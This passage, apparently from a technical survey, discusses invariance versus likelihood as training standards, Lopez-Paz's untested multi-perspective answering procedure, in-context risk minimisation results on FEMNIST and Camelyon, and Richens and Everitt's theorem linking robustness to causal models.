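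A diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object. This counts against the idea that modelling every pixel makes a classifier rely on the right ones. It doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because the two models Fathi and colleagues compared were trained on captioned images rather than a labelled dataset with a known shortcut.

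### Likelihood and truth

Large language models learn mainly by maximising likelihood, which means making the next word of the training text as probable as possible. In *Against All Likelihood*, published in November 2026, Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is the wrong standard for truth. Unlikely things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery, so a true statement can be improbable. Repeating a falsehood often enough in the training text also makes it probable.

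He proposes invariance as the better standard, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible changes of perspective. For example, the length of an object depends on how fast the observer is moving, but relativity defines an interval in space-time that is the same for all observers. IRM applies this idea to prediction, with environments as the perspectives.

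The lottery example is not a strong objection to likelihood. A low probability is correct for any ticket before the draw, but a model given the announced result can assign the winning ticket a high probability. The example shows only that a statement's probability without the relevant evidence is a poor guide to whether it is true.

The argument about repetition is stronger. Suppose one source prints "The capital of France is Berlin" 900 times, and nine others each print the sentence with "Paris" ten times. In the pooled text, 91% of these sentences name Berlin. Lopez-Paz points out that we would dismiss a claim in the biggest source if all the others contradicted it.

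But strict invariance doesn't select Paris either, because one source in ten disagrees. To reach the right answer, we have to count each source once and accept a majority, or rule the deviant source inadmissible. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that nobody has a recipe for choosing the admissible changes. On Nozick's account, scientists revise their list of facts and their list of admissible changes in light of each other. Invariance also doesn't guarantee truth, since a popular myth can appear in all ten sources.

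A model with a lower average loss can also be less accurate. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 49% on each of two yes-or-no questions gets both wrong, with an average loss of 0.71. A model that gives the correct answers probabilities of 99% and 1% gets one right, but its average loss is 2.31. Choosing between them by likelihood would therefore select the model that gets both wrong. This problem comes from the models' confidence and would arise even within a single environment.

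### A procedure without experiments

Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons. A label carries only a few bits of information, which leaves many possible mechanisms open, and the two-level optimisation problem is so hard that researchers had to approximate it. He suggests that language models could do better because they write out long answers, and he sketches a way to test for invariance when a model answers a question:

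1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant circumstances could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
3. Ask it what is invariant across these answers, and return that.
4. Optionally, train the model further on the question and the invariant answer.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. An existing technique, self-consistency, asks the same question repeatedly and takes the most common answer. If two specialists diagnose one disease and the third diagnoses another, a majority vote returns the first disease. Lopez-Paz's procedure would return only what all three accept, perhaps that the patient has inflammation. If they agree on nothing, the model should decline to answer. With too many perspectives, what they agree on may be too vague to be useful.

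Written reasoning could also reveal a shortcut that can't be seen from a label alone. A classifier outputs only "waterbird", but a language model might write that it doesn't recognise the bird and is guessing from the water behind it. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which Lopez-Paz notes is uncertain.

Lopez-Paz reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the procedure improves accuracy. All the perspectives come from one model trained on one body of text, so they can share an error that runs through that text, and better prompts can't fix that weakness. He accepts this and says that finding such errors would require other models, outside documents or experiments.

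He names the *scaling hypothesis* as the main counterargument. With enough data, training would cover every correlation in every environment, and a separate principle of invariance would be unnecessary. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so any deployed model will partly be working outside its training distribution. This shows that more data can't cover everything, but it doesn't show that an invariance procedure would handle the new cases better than a larger likelihood-trained model.

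### Context as environment

A language model conditions on the preceding text, so likelihood training doesn't have to produce a single prediction rule for all its data. If the text says that a passage comes from a propaganda leaflet, the model can predict different claims than it would for an encyclopedia. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka, Lopez-Paz et al., 2023) applies this idea to new environments.

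In-context risk minimisation (ICRM) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of examples, with each sequence drawn from one training environment. The transformer predicts each example's label from that example's input and the earlier inputs, but not the earlier labels. In a new environment, it receives unlabelled inputs one at a time and can use the earlier ones to adjust its predictions.

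In theory, ICRM behaves like ERM when there is no context. As the context from a training environment grows, its predictions approach the best ones for that environment, provided the context reveals what distinguishes that environment. The table gives average accuracy (%) in new environments. "Mixed" is a version of ICRM whose training sequences combine examples from all environments, so it doesn't use environment labels.

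| Dataset | Environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 inputs | ICRM, 100 inputs | Mixed, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writers | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angles | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Camelyon | Hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Types of image damage | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

Results on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, match the theory. Without context, ICRM is about as accurate as ERM. With 25 characters from a new writer as context, it is about eight percentage points more accurate, and accuracy for the hardest writers rises from 59.0% under ERM to 69.3%. The mixed version gains much less, so the improvement depends largely on grouping the training data by writer.

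The largest gain, on Camelyon, has a different cause. ICRM scores 92.0% there before it has seen any other slide from the new hospital, and context slightly lowers its accuracy. Grouping the training data by hospital makes no difference. The transformer alone does not explain the gain, because the same network trained without context scored only 50.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context teaches the network better features. If so, the result is weak evidence about adapting to an environment. Camelyon scores also vary widely between studies. ERM reached 68.6% in Gupta and colleagues' experiments and 78.3% in those of Li and colleagues.

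According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), context, meaning other inputs from the same environment, is useful only if a single input does not already reveal its environment. One handwritten letter reveals little about its writer's habits, so more letters from the same writer help. If every scanner leaves a visible mark on its images, one image is enough to identify the hospital, and more images add no information about the environment.

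Gupta and colleagues see ICRM as a way of finding invariance by adding information instead of removing it. Suppose Y = X1 + μ + noise, where μ is the average of another input, X2, in the environment. The best rule based on X1 alone differs between environments because its constant term changes with μ. If the rule can also use μ, X1 + μ is correct in every environment. Gupta and colleagues point out that this can go too far, because if each environment contains a single person, we can always find a rule that is invariant within it.

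They prove that a method of this kind can still make the best possible predictions in environments unlike those in training, but only under conditions that exclude the reversal in Coloured MNIST. In a Gaussian version of that problem, the digit feature for label 1 averages 0.5 everywhere, while the colour feature averages 0.6 or 0.8 in training and −0.8 in the test. All signs are reversed for the other label. Unlabelled test data can reveal two clusters, at (0.5, −0.8) and (−0.5, 0.8), but not which label each cluster has.

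The guarantee covers only environments closer to a training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. The cluster at (0.5, −0.8) belongs to label 1, but it is 1.4 away from the nearest training average for label 1 and 1.0 away from the nearest one for the other label. A method that matches clusters by distance would therefore get nearly every clear case wrong. The generative model of Coloured MNIST succeeded because it assumed a fixed link between digit and label, an assumption ICRM does not make. Gupta and colleagues warn that models might adapt towards harmful spurious correlations, but they did not test a reversal like this one. They compared ICRM with ERM and two adaptive methods, but not with IRM.

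ICRM lets the answer change with the context, which makes sense when the right answer depends on context. For example, how to read a scrawled letter depends on who wrote it. Lopez-Paz's procedure keeps only what stays the same across contexts, which makes sense for a question such as the capital of France. Choosing between them requires someone to decide whether the right answer depends on context.

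### What robustness to every shift requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent must know nearly everything relevant about causes to do well after any change in its environment. An agent here is any system that chooses a decision to achieve a goal, including a classifier that chooses a label.

They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the agent's average score in an environment and the best score possible there with the same inputs. The conditions are:

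- The decision does not influence the variables that determine the score. Prediction meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The agent has low regret under every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for example by setting it to 1 or adding 3 to it.

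Under these conditions, and apart from finely tuned exceptions, the decisions of an agent with zero regret determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its score. If the regret is small but nonzero, the decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

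The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1 without any inputs, and that Y is 1 with a probability of 30%. The agent acts on this probability, but we don't know it. We tell the agent that we will set Y to 1 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so the probability that Y is 1 becomes 0.3 + 0.7q. An agent with no regret switches its guess from 0 to 1 when this reaches one half, at q = 2/7. We can then calculate the 30% from the value of q at which the agent switched.

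The same test can reveal causal direction if we set another variable, X, to 1 before repeating it. If X causes Y and setting X to 1 raises the probability of Y = 1 from 30% to 45%, the agent switches at q = 1/11 instead of 2/7. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, so the agent still switches at 2/7. An agent with a permitted regret of 0.02 might switch slightly too early or too late, which would put our estimate of the 30% probability off by up to about 1.4 percentage points.

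The choice between an invariant predictor and a full model depends largely on what "robust" means. On two-bit Coloured MNIST, the digit-only rule is right 75% of the time in every environment, but where colour matches the label 10% of the time, the best rule is right 90% of the time, so the invariant rule's regret is 15 percentage points. The invariant rule is robust in that its accuracy is guaranteed, but not in Richens and Everitt's sense, which requires low regret, so their theorem does not imply that it contains a causal model. Getting close to 90% wherever colour is informative requires information about how colour depends on the label in each environment, which invariant learning discards.

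The theorem also doesn't require a full model when only some variables can change. If an analyst knows that new environments will change only the colours, the agent doesn't have to handle changes to the digits or labels. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, but they leave open how much.

The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a causal model. In one of the paper's examples, Y causes X and the training data show only how often each pair of values occurs. Without further assumptions, these data are equally compatible with X causing Y, so no learner can have low regret under all changes to both variables. Unlabelled inputs from changed environments, or text describing the causal relation, could in principle settle the direction. The theorem applies however an agent was trained, so it is compatible with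 the scaling hypothesis, but a low training loss on pooled data does not establish that a model meets the theorem's conditions.

Even when an agent meets them, the result concerns what we can work out from its decisions. It doesn't show that the agent stores a causal graph in any recognisable form, or that it would correctly answer questions about what causes what.
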